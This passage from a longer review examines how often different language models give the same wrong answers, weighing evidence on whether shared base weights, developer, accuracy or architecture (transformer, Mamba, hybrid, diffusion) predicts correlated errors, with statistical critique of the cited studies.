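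The samples are tiny, and a 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 15 runs from 42% to 85%. The three comparisons also use the same GPT-4.1 answers and largely the same questions, so they aren't independent. The permutation baseline corrects for a model's tendency to pick certain letters, but not for one wrong option being more plausible than the others on a particular question. Some of the questions may also be faulty. All four models missed six of the 46, including one where the key gives B and every model answered D. Ding calls the comparison exploratory, which seems right.

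### Larger tests of newer models

Tieman and Markou (2026) made the broadest measurement on recent models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models from 20 developers, including versions of GPT-5.6, on ten sets of benchmark questions, five times per question. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, two models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were spread evenly over the options (with four options, the multiple can't exceed 3). Kim and colleagues found means of 3.3 times the chance level on Hugging Face and 1.8 times on HELM, so the pattern seems to persist in newer models.

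Tieman and Markou also used a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, they measured how often the wrong answers of the other 36 models coincide on the same questions, and counted only agreement beyond that. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means that whenever either model is wrong, both give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou then sorted the pairs into five groups by how similarly the two models write. The average score was 0.17 in the most similar group and 0.09 in the least similar. Even the least similar pairs therefore agreed slightly more than chance, partly because some questions are harder than others, which this baseline doesn't fully correct for.

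In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of 15 models, models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is probably the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. That share is never lower than the agreement rate between pairs of models and is usually higher, so the 87% shouldn't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 60%.

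In other studies from 2026, models judge or verify statements. Hossain and colleagues tested leading models on RewardBench, a test of AI judges. The mean error correlation between models from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 on three sets of factual statements. On all three, the two models agreed on wrong verdicts more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

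### When every model is wrong

Agreement between pairs doesn't show how often all the models in a larger group are wrong on the same item. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction between two sentences that didn't contradict each other.

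Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the Adlam script runs from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If the models were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

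However, the answer key is Fukui's own database, and 75 of the 172 items are about whether a script has a religious use. The models answered yes to all 75, while the database's answer is no. The models may well be right, since people have written religious texts in many scripts. The other 97 items are stronger evidence of shared errors. If the models' errors were unrelated, each model would still have to be wrong about 44% of the time to produce that many unanimous errors. Like Kohli's calculation, this one treats all items as equally hard, so it exaggerates how surprising the unanimous errors are.

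### A possible exception

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) seems to contradict the other studies. The two best models in its test, Claude and Gemini, were among the least alike, with a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks. A group of weaker models had correlations of around 0.90 with one another.

The study scores each response on a continuous scale, which it calls fidelity deviation, so the correlation of 0.12 shows only whether Claude and Gemini score badly on the same tasks, not whether they rarely give the same wrong answer. With 62 tasks, it is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. Spiro's forecasts, which used older versions of the same two models, gave 0.74. The overlap evidently depends a good deal on the task and the measure, so a low figure on one kind of work doesn't guarantee independence on another.

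## Does architecture, developer or accuracy best predict agreement?

The best predictor depends on which models are compared. Among the open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, two models are most likely to agree on wrong answers if they have the same architecture label, which usually means that both derive from the same family of base models. Among the mostly commercial models on HELM, accuracy predicts agreement much better than a shared developer does. Neither dataset is much use for judging the effect of architecture in the strict sense, because nearly all the models in both are transformers.

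### Kim and colleagues' regression

Kim and colleagues estimated these effects with a regression, which finds the weighted sum of factors that best predicts an outcome. Each observation is a pair of models, and the outcome is the pair's both-wrong agreement rate. A factor's weight, called its coefficient, shows how much the rate changes when that factor changes and the others stay the same.

For Hugging Face, leaving out the terms for the models' sizes and a few others, the result is

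rate = 39.8 + 7.6 (if same label) + 6.6 (if same developer) + 1.4*a*₁ + 1.3*a*₂ + 2.3*a*₁*a*₂.

The rate is in percent, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two models' accuracies in standard deviations above or below the average. In Kim and colleagues' published list of models, the average accuracy is about 46% and the standard deviation is about 7 points, so a model that scores 53% has *a* = 1 and one that scores 39% has *a* = −1. The last term, the interaction, raises the rate when both models are above average or both are below it, and lowers the rate when one is above and the other below.

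Two average models with different labels and different developers should thus give the same wrong answer on 39.8% of the questions they both miss. For two average adaptations of Qwen, the prediction is 47.4% if different people made them and 54.0% if the same person made both.

| Effect on the both-wrong agreement rate, in percentage points | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture label | +7.6 | not available |
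| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| One model's accuracy higher by one standard deviation | +1.4 | +5.5 |
| The other model's accuracy higher by one standard deviation | +1.3 | +5.4 |
| Interaction of the two accuracies | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Share of variation explained (*R*²) | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The table rows for a single model's accuracy estimate the same effect because Kim and colleagues put the two models of each pair in random order, so the small gap between 1.4 and 1.3 is noise. HELM has no figure for architecture because many of its models are proprietary and their developers don't publish the design.

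The résumé data give a less certain result. Here, agreement is the correlation between two models' residuals (their ratings minus the human ratings), and a model's accuracy is the correlation between its ratings and the human ones. A common developer adds 0.021 to an average residual correlation of about 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.046, so the true effect could be zero. The developer effect is clearer, at 0.034, when Kim and colleagues correlate the ratings themselves. Accuracy has a larger effect on the residual correlation, which rises by about 0.09 if both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy. But these results come from 20 models and one set of subjective human ratings.

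### How much accuracy adds

For two Hugging Face models that are each one standard deviation above average, the predicted rate is 1.4 + 1.3 + 2.3 = 5.0 points higher than for an average pair, less than the 7.6 points for a shared label. When both are two standard deviations above average, the interaction term is four times as large and the total is about 14 points, nearly twice the effect of the label.

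That second figure is based on little data. Only six of the 349 models reach an accuracy of about 60%, which is two standard deviations above average. Four of those six have the same architecture label and exactly the same number of weights, 77.97 billion, so they are probably versions of one model.

On HELM, one standard deviation is enough to make accuracy dominant. It adds 5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6, or about 13.6 points, six times the effect of a common developer. (Two standard deviations above average would be an accuracy of more than 90%, which no model on the list reached.)

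Some of the contrast between the leaderboards comes from measuring accuracy in standard deviations. HELM's models range from 29% to well above 80%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Kim and colleagues had already limited the Hugging Face data to the top of the leaderboard, so the accuracies there are closer together and their standard deviation is smaller. Accuracy still matters more on HELM when the step is the same size, but the difference is smaller than in the table. If both models in an average pair improve by ten points of accuracy, the formulas predict that agreement will rise by about 13 points on HELM and 8 or 9 on Hugging Face.

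The interaction also changes what the accuracy effect means. It helps to work out the prediction for strong and weak models in every combination, compared with an average pair:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| One above, one below | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Both one standard deviation below average | −0.4 | −8.3 |

On HELM, stronger models agree with each other more often than weaker ones do, as Kim and colleagues say. On Hugging Face, two weak models agree almost as often as two average ones, and a strong model and a weak one agree least. Much of the accuracy effect on Hugging Face comes from models of similar accuracy agreeing with each other.

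An alternative regression in the paper's appendix shows this even more clearly. Its outcome is the number of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number that at least one of them misses. On Hugging Face, the separate effects of the two accuracies disappear (+0.04 and −0.06 points), while the interaction stays at 2.3. A pair of strong models and a pair of weak models each score about 2 points above average on this measure. This is partly due to the definition, because when one model misses many more questions than the other, most of its misses can't be shared. On HELM, a pair of strong models still gains 8 points. So the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors holds on HELM with either measure, but on Hugging Face only with the main one.

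### Large effects that explain little

A factor can have a large effect on the pairs that share it and still explain almost none of the variation among all pairs, if few pairs share it. This is true of the developer effect on Hugging Face. If each uploader counts as a developer, as seems likely, only about 700 of the 60,726 pairs (just over 1%) share a developer, and about 300 of those are pairs of Alibaba's own Qwen models. About 18,700 pairs (31%) share an architecture label.

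Kim and colleagues report that all the factors together explain 34% of the variation on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, but they don't divide it among the factors. The published coefficients allow a rough division. If a share *p* of the pairs has some feature and its coefficient is *b*, the feature contributes *b*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) to the variance. This gives about 12 for the label (7.6² × 0.31 × 0.69) and about 0.5 for the developer. The three accuracy terms together contribute about 9 (1.4² + 1.3² + 2.3²), and the difference in size between the two models, which was left out above, contributes about 5.

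By this estimate, the label accounts for a little under half of the explained variation on Hugging Face, accuracy for a third, and the developer for about 2%. These shares are only approximate because the calculation treats the factors as unrelated, although they are related. In the same calculation for HELM, accuracy accounts for nearly all of the explained variation.

A common developer adds 6.6 points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on HELM, even though the Hugging Face figure excludes the effect of a common label and the HELM figure doesn't. The likely reason is that models by the same developer on Hugging Face are often near-duplicates. One hobbyist, for example, contributed five adaptations of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, all of which score 54%. On HELM, the pairs from one developer include Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained separately and which differ enormously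 in size. Buying two models from different companies therefore seems to give less protection against shared mistakes than the Hugging Face coefficient suggests.

### What the architecture label covers

The label is the name of the software class that loads the model, such as LlamaForCausalLM. Of the 349 models, 156 have the Qwen2 label, 108 the Llama label, 35 the Gemma 2 label, 20 the Mistral label and 12 the Phi-3 label. The other 18 have rarer labels or none. Nearly two-thirds of same-label pairs are therefore pairs of Qwen2 models, and most of the rest are pairs of Llama models.

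Alibaba uploaded only 22 of the 156 Qwen2 models. Nearly all the others seem to be adaptations of its models, or merges that average the weights of several adaptations. Many pairs of Qwen2 models have the same starting weights. Others don't, because Alibaba trained a separate base model for each size and generation of Qwen, but it probably trained them on much the same data.

Kim and colleagues could have looked at base models directly, because the leaderboard data table published by Hugging Face has separate columns for architecture and base model. BrainCog-8B-0.1-Instruct, for instance, is listed with the architecture LlamaForCausalLM and the base model Meta-Llama-3-8B. Kim and colleagues write that their selection of models makes it possible to study the effect of a shared base model, but their regression uses the architecture label and leaves out the base model.

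The base-model column would need cleaning first. The table classifies StableBeluga2 as a fine-tuned model with the Llama label but lists it as its own base. It also lists many merges as their own base. Someone would have to trace these models by hand or compare their weights.

The label is an imperfect proxy for common weights. It groups Llama with the separately trained Falcon3 and DeepSeek models, and it separates some models that probably have common weights. For example, InternLM2.5-20B-Chat and a "llamafied" version of InternLM2.5-20B both have 19.86 billion weights but carry different labels. OpenBuddy's adaptation of Qwen2.5-14B, which OpenBuddy also converted to the Llama format, is labelled as a Llama model too. Both kinds of error make the same-label and different-label groups more alike, so the 7.6 points probably underestimate what common weights add.

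The coefficients for sharing an architecture label hardly measure the effect of architecture. Qwen2, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 have separate labels, but they are all transformers with fairly small differences in design. The only Mamba model on the list, Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct, has its own label, so its 348 pairs are all in the different-label group, along with nearly 17,000 pairs of a Qwen with a Llama. The coefficients would therefore barely change even if Mamba made completely different mistakes from every transformer.

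Shared weights may also explain part of the accuracy effect on Hugging Face. Adaptations of the same base model tend to have similar scores. Many built on Qwen2.5-14B score between 50% and 54%, while most built on Llama 3.1 8B score between 36% and 39%. Two models from the Qwen group are both above average and two from the Llama group are both below it, so the interaction term is positive for both pairs. The regression corrects for shared weights only to the extent that the label and the models' sizes identify the base model. This is less of a problem on HELM, which excludes hobbyists' adaptations.

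### Mixture-of-experts models and size

The only real design difference included in the Hugging Face regression is whether each model is a mixture-of-experts transformer. The coefficients for the two models in a pair are 0.1 and 0.5 points, with confidence intervals from −0.5 to 0.7 and from −0.1 to 1.1. Mixture-of-experts models therefore agree with other models about as often as dense ones do. Judging by their names, fewer than ten models on the list are mixture-of-experts models, and the regression doesn't test whether two of these agree especially often with each other.

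A model's size matters very little after controlling for its accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) adds about 0.1 points to agreement. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors. That is true, but the regression suggests that larger models agree more because they are more accurate.

The difference in size between two models has a clearer effect. Each standard deviation of difference lowers the rate by 2.2 points, more than either model's accuracy adds on its own. Models of similar size might learn similar things from their training data and fail in similar places. But fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so two models with the same label and exactly the same size very often have the same base model. There are dozens of Llama-label models with 8.03 billion weights, and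 dozens more with 70.55 billion. Part of the size effect is therefore probably due to shared base models, which should have their own variable.

### Why 60,726 pairs are not 60,726 observations

The published standard errors are very small. The standard error for the effect of a shared label is less than 0.1 points, and the estimate of 7.6 points is more than 100 standard errors from zero. These standard errors are based on the assumption that the pairs are independent, but the pairs come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs.

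If the leaderboard recorded one model's answers incorrectly, all 348 of its pairs would have unusually low agreement, and the regression would count one recording error as 348 observations. Something like this may well have happened to Llama-3-70B-Instruct in Bradley's data.

This problem is worst for accuracy, because accuracy is a property of a single model, not of a pair. Suppose, for illustration, that models' general tendency to agree with others varies for reasons unrelated to accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the accuracy coefficient should then be about 3/√349, or 0.16 points, which is four times the published figure, though an effect of 1.4 points would still be clear.

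But the 349 models aren't independent either. If they are variations on about 20 base models, the standard error is closer to 3/√20, or 0.67, and an effect of 1.4 points is only about twice that. On HELM, even if each of the 15 companies counts as one observation, the standard error is 0.77, and the effect of 5.5 points is still seven times as large. So HELM's 71 models provide much stronger evidence for accuracy as a predictor than the far larger Hugging Face dataset does.

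Tieman and Markou deal with part of this problem in their study of 38 models and 703 pairs. They split each quantity they measure for a pair, *x*ᵢⱼ, into four parts:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *g*ᵢ + *g*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ show how far each of the two models is typically above or below it, and *e*ᵢⱼ is what remains for this pair. If one model agrees unusually often with all the others, its *g* is high, and the agreement is attributed to that model instead of being treated as many separate coincidences. Tieman and Markou then look for relationships among the remainders. The correction matters because properties of single models account for 58.6% of the variation in how the study's main similarity measure ranks pairs.

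This method could still estimate the effects of a shared label and a shared developer in Kim and colleagues' data, since those are properties of pairs. It would remove the separate effects of the two models' accuracies and leave only their interaction. Tieman and Markou therefore keep the product of the two accuracies in their regression, to allow for cases such as pairs of weak models. The method doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates, because if ten models are copies of one base model, all 45 pairs among them will have high remainders.

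### Goel and colleagues' accuracy bands

Goel and colleagues avoided several of these problems by choosing their pairs more carefully. They used 130 official releases from ten developers on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, excluding hobbyists' adaptations. They sorted the models by accuracy into five bands of about 26 each, then calculated each model's average CAPA with other developers' models in the same band.

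This design compares models of similar accuracy, so a gap in accuracy within a pair can't produce the result. It also leaves out pairs from the same developer, which removes most of the effect of shared weights. Goel and colleagues applied it to 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro and to 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models did poorly.

On both benchmarks, CAPA rises strongly with accuracy. The increase appears in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each and give noisier results. Together with the HELM results, this is the best evidence that accurate models make more similar mistakes even when different companies built them.

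The trend doesn't depend on CAPA's use of probabilities, which matters because CAPA also rises when models become more confident. The trend remains when Goel and colleagues count only each model's chosen answer, and when they use error consistency instead of CAPA. It also remains in a version of CAPA that measures agreement among all the models in a band at once, though that version includes pairs from the same developer.

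One measure, the similarity that Goel and colleagues calculate from the Jensen–Shannon distance, is flat and noisy across the bands. The distance compares the probabilities that two models give to all the options. This isn't strong evidence against the trend, because the measure doesn't adjust for accuracy and can be very high for two inaccurate models. If both spread their probability almost evenly over ten options, the distance between them is close to zero even if they share no particular mistake, while two confident models that disagree on a question are far apart.

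Some of the increase at the lower end probably reflects the same difference between guessing and making consistent mistakes. The 130 models include Pythia-160M and the smallest Flan-T5 models, which can hardly do much better than guess on MMLU-Pro. Models that guess make random mistakes, so they have no consistent errors in common. As models improve, their mistakes become less random, and agreement has to rise from near zero. This is less worrying than good models becoming more alike as they get better, so the increase among the upper bands is what matters to a buyer choosing between leading models.

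The most accurate models on the list are also mostly the newest, and newer models may have more training data in common. Goel and colleagues found that agreement rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models (those fine-tuned to follow instructions) than among base models. They suggest that developers may use similar instruction datasets. If so, accuracy is partly a marker for recent training methods, and a model that reached the same accuracy with different data might not share as many errors with the others. The study's design can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of training methods. It also can't rule out that strong models agree because the questions they still miss have more tempting wrong options.

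A model can also be built on another developer's weights. Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B is listed as an Nvidia model, so Goel and colleagues' rule allows comparisons between it and Mistral AI's models. Few official releases are like this, though, and they are unlikely to produce a trend across all five bands.

### Families in other kinds of task

The weak developer effect on HELM fits with results from tasks other than factual multiple-choice questions. When Hossain and colleagues had leading models judge pairs of responses, errors were about as correlated within Google's Gemini family as between models from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Fermi estimation, in which models make rough numerical estimates of quantities they can't look up.

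The study covers 105 pairs of small models. For each question, it averages a model's errors over repeated answers and correlates the averages between models. The mean correlation is 0.827, but questions with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure, and methods that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67. Pairs from the same family don't have distinguishably higher correlations than other pairs.

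Two single answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 across four versions of the analysis, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for different models. This supports the view that identical weights matter a great deal and a common family much less. But few of the 105 pairs were from the same family, so the study could easily miss an effect as small as the 2.2 points that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

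## Does changing the architecture change the mistakes?

Leaderboards can't show whether architecture changes the mistakes, because almost every model on them is a transformer. Adding many Mamba models wouldn't be enough, because developers who choose an unusual architecture also choose their own training text, length of training and fine-tuning. If their model makes unusual mistakes, any of these choices could be the reason.

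Without a controlled comparison, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of data. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between two models' right and wrong answers. It attributes the mistakes that the models didn't share to differences in architecture and training. But the correlation between models with the same design would also be below 1. In the study of Fermi estimates, even two answers from the same small model had a correlation of only 0.73 to 0.91. Fukui says that four models' shared errors about writing systems are independent of architecture, and he attributes them to the text that all the models learned from. Yet all four are probably transformers, and neither his study nor ORCA varied the architecture while keeping the training data the same.

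Goel and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of architecture by comparing a Mamba model with a transformer from the same developer. Other researchers have trained networks with different designs on identical text, which is a much better control, but they measured word probabilities or accuracy instead of shared wrong answers.

### Goel and colleagues' Mamba comparison

Goel and colleagues compared two models with 7 billion weights from the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3 series, a Mamba model and a transformer. They calculated CAPA between these two, and between each of them and two outside transformers, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B v0.3. They chose outside models whose accuracy was within 5% of the Mamba model's. They did this separately for the base and instruction-tuned versions.

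| CAPA between | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make models more diverse. The base models fit this conclusion, since Falcon's transformer and Mamba models are more similar to each other than to Llama or Mistral. The instruction-tuned models fit it less well, because the Falcon transformer is more similar to Llama and Mistral than to Falcon's Mamba model.

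Other comparisons keep the outside model the same and change only the Falcon model. The instruction-tuned Llama has a CAPA of 0.173 with the Falcon transformer and 0.067 with the Falcon Mamba. In all four of these comparisons, CAPA is 55% to 63% lower for the Mamba model. At face value, changing the architecture removed more than half of the agreement.

There are good reasons to doubt this result. Goel and colleagues matched the accuracy of Llama and Mistral to that of the Mamba model, but they didn't require the Falcon transformer to match. If the transformer is more accurate, its CAPA with other models will probably be higher for that reason alone. The published figures also all include the models' probabilities, so a less confident Mamba model would look less similar to every other model even if it chose the same answers. The two Falcon models share a developer, but they may not have learned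 from the same text.

Fine-tuning makes a larger difference than architecture in these figures. CAPA between Llama and either Falcon model is about four times as high after instruction tuning, and the increase with Mistral is larger. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that agreement rises more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. For that finding, they compared models only within each group.

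The Mamba comparison is best treated as a pilot study. It covers one Mamba model in two versions and reports no confidence intervals. Depending on which rows one compares, it supports either the conclusion that changing the architecture changes the mistakes or the conclusion that it doesn't.

### Three architectures trained on the same text

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared three architectures trained on the same data. They trained 18 small models: six transformers with 160 million weights, six Mamba models with 130 million and six RWKV models with 169 million. For each of six random seeds, they trained one model of each architecture, using the same sequences of web text at each step. All the models used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Each model was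 trained for 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

They then tested the models on nearly 78,000 words, each in a different sentence from the web that did not appear in the training text. For each word, they recorded the log probability that each model gave it based on the preceding words in the sentence, and they correlated these values between models. From step 80 onward, the correlation was at least 0.93, whether or not the two models had the same architecture.

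Networks that handle earlier words in quite different ways gave similar probabilities to tens of thousands of words. This is the best evidence that architecture has little effect on what a language model predicts.

However, a correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds. Michaelov and colleagues show that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the context. Any working language model has to learn these regularities. The correlation was already 0.93 after 80 training steps, or about 42 million tokens, when the models had probably learned little beyond common words and phrases.

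Benchmark questions depend on finer distinctions. Two models can both rate "Canberra" as a much rarer word than "the" and still give different answers when asked whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained, which is easily enough for models to answer such questions differently. The figure is also a lower bound for every pair of models, so it doesn't show whether two transformers agree more closely than a transformer and a Mamba model do.

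A benchmark can't settle this because the models are so small that they would do little better than guess. The result also may not hold for large models. Michaelov and colleagues also analyzed transformers with up to 12 billion weights and found that, as training went on, the larger models' predictions moved further from those based on word frequency and short phrases. The simple patterns that small models share should therefore explain less of what large models do.

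### Where Mamba fails and transformers don't

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues made a similar comparison with much larger models. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model (a faster successor), each with about 8 billion weights, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on several common tests of language understanding, but did far worse on some formats of MMLU.

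| MMLU accuracy, after five example questions | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses a letter from A to D | 46.3% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| The model sees no options, and the most probable answer text counts | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.2% |

Waleffe and colleagues conclude that the Mamba models had the same knowledge as the transformer but hadn't learned to give their answers as multiple-choice letters. Attention makes it easy to match an answer's text to the letter beside it. Mamba-2 also learned to do this with more training. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it scored 48.7% in the standard format, compared with 50.1% for a transformer trained on the same data.

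This matters for studies of error agreement, most of which use lettered options. A Mamba model that scores 28% is close to guessing, so, like OLMo-7B on HELM, it should match other models' wrong answers only by chance. A researcher might mistake this low agreement for independent knowledge when the cause is trouble with the format. A milder version of the same problem may have lowered Falcon Mamba's CAPA. The equal scores in the second format don't prove that the models miss the same questions, though, and Waleffe and colleagues didn't compare their answers question by question.

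More training didn't fix the Mamba models' weakness at Phonebook, a task in which a model reads a list of names and phone numbers and then has to give one person's number. The transformer was almost always right for lists of up to about 4,000 tokens, the longest text it had seen in training. The Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after 3.5 trillion tokens of training. Their wrong answers usually shared several digits with the right number, as one would expect if a compressed state keeps only an imprecise record of each entry. The Mamba models did better when the prompt named the person before the list, but they still failed on longer lists.

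When models copy numbers from a long document, their architecture clearly affects which mistakes they make. A transformer should catch many of a Mamba model's copying errors, but the Mamba model can't correct a transformer that is already almost always right. Most benchmark questions are much shorter than 500 tokens, so Mamba's weakness at copying may have little effect on the mistakes that leaderboards record.

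In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a failure that occurs even in short texts. They gave small networks several orderings of the same three numbers, followed by one of those orderings in reverse. If the last sequence is 37, 92, 28, the network has to locate 28, 92, 37 among the earlier ones. Transformers learned this task easily, but Mamba had difficulty.

Chen and colleagues traced the problem to a convolution that Mamba applies before the tokens reach the state-space part of the network. The convolution blends each token with the few before it and weights each position differently, so a sequence and its reverse produce quite different mixtures. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a path around the convolution and information about each token's position. The weakness therefore comes from one component, and other state-space models don't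 necessarily have it.

Another of their experiments tests what a network learns when the training data don't determine the answer. Suppose the symbol 3 means "add 5" and 4 means "subtract 2". The network is trained on many pairs of symbols, and for nearly all of them the right answer comes from applying one rule after the other. The pair 3–4 is an exception with its own rule, such as "subtract 6". The training data do not include 4–3, so the network could apply the two separate rules and add 3, or treat the order as irrelevant and subtract 6.

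When Mamba learned one of the two solutions, it nearly always learned the separate rules. Earlier work had found that a transformer can learn either one, depending on the size of its initial random weights. So two networks can learn different rules from identical data because of differences in their design. If this also happens with ordinary text, changing the architecture could change a model's false beliefs as well as its ability to copy. That would be a large extrapolation from short sequences of numbers, and none of these experiments tests it.

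### Mamba's internal representations

Researchers can also compare networks' representations, the lists of numbers that the networks compute from a text. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compares the representations of four transformers and one Mamba model, each with between 1 and 2 billion weights. Despite the title, the four transformers differ mainly in their developers, data and dimensions.

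For each of 160 short texts, Gabriel and colleagues found the other text with the most similar representation in a given model. They then counted how often this closest text was the same in two models. By chance, it would be the same less than 1% of the time. On average, it was the same for 39% of the texts when both models were transformers, and for 23% when one was a transformer and the other was the Mamba model. With a second set of texts, the figures were 47% and 31%. In both sets, the four pairs of models that included Mamba were the least similar of the ten pairs.

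These figures come from the last layer of each network, and the gap almost disappears three-quarters of the way through the network. Gabriel and colleagues also fitted formulas that translate one model's representations into another's. The best formula connected Mamba with one of the transformers, so Mamba may hold much the same information in a different arrangement. They also averaged the representations over all the tokens in a text, which may suit Mamba less well than the other models. The study included only one Mamba model, so something other than its architecture could explain the difference.

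The same five models answered 24 questions that required looking up a value in the prompt. Mamba got 11 right (46%), and Pythia, the weakest transformer that produced usable answers, got 13 (54%). Mamba had beaten Pythia on the three other tasks, so the result fits Mamba's known weakness at retrieval. Gabriel and colleagues didn't test whether the unusual representations contributed to this result.

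### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space or other recurrent layers. There seem to be no published figures for error agreement between a hybrid and a transformer, but two comparisons suggest what to expect.

Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, only four attention layers, and 28 layers that process each token separately. It scored higher than their transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. A version with further training on long texts could find the right number in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens. A few attention layers thus seem to remove the copying mistakes that most clearly distinguish Mamba from a transformer, so a hybrid's mistakes may be less independent of a transformer's than a pure Mamba model's are.

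*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares two models from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B. The institute trained both with closely matched data, tokenizers and methods, so most of the difference between them should come from the architecture. Li and Merrill recorded the probability that each model gave to the actual next token at each position in a large collection of texts.

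The hybrid did slightly better overall. On average, it gave nouns, verbs and other content words about 4% more probability than the transformer did, and function words such as "of" and "the" about 2% more. Its advantage almost vanished when the next token completed a long phrase that had appeared earlier in the text, because attention alone is good enough at copying.

Artificial tests showed larger differences. In one, the models read a text that gave two people or things different attributes, and later had to identify which one had a particular attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance up to 1,024 tokens, while the transformer was wrong more often than right at some intermediate distances. The transformer was better at predicting a closing bracket or tag after a long gap. The two models' mistakes on these tasks probably wouldn't coincide, though typical benchmark questions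 may rarely test either skill.

Li and Merrill also analyzed three models with 1 billion weights trained on the same mixture of data: a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network had about the same average loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but the recurrent network was better at predicting new content words and worse at continuing repeated phrases. On repeated phrases, the transformer and the hybrid, which both use attention, gave the right token roughly 10 to 20% more probability than the recurrent network did. Models with the same average loss can therefore differ in which tokens they predict well, just as models with equal accuracy can fail on different questions. Average differences in probability don't show how often two models would give the same wrong answer, so researchers would still have to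 compare the Olmo pair question by question on a benchmark.

### Diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order, so its answers might seem likely to be independent of an autoregressive model's.

Diffusion isn't strictly an architecture, however. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares diffusion and autoregressive models that have the same architecture and data and differ only in the order in which they learn to predict tokens. Some diffusion models also start from an autoregressive model's weights. According to *DiffRetriever* (2026), the diffusion model Dream started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, while another, LLaDA, was trained from scratch. Dream could therefore repeat mistakes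 that Qwen2.5 had learned.

*Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing mistakes. It counts the programming problems solved by at least one of three diffusion models and those solved by at least one of three autoregressive models. Both groups solved 367 problems, only the autoregressive models solved another 149, and only the diffusion models solved another 105. So of the 621 problems that any of the six models solved, 41% were solved by only one group.

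This is weaker evidence of different mistakes than it looks, because it lacks a baseline. Two groups of three autoregressive models would also solve partly different problems, particularly if they came from different developers. The three counts also leave out the problems that neither group solved, so they don't give an error correlation. Li and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish an inherent advantage for either method. Dream and Qwen2.5 would make a more useful pair, because they have the same architecture and starting weights, but no study seems to have measured how often they give the same wrong answer.

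### Overlapping training data

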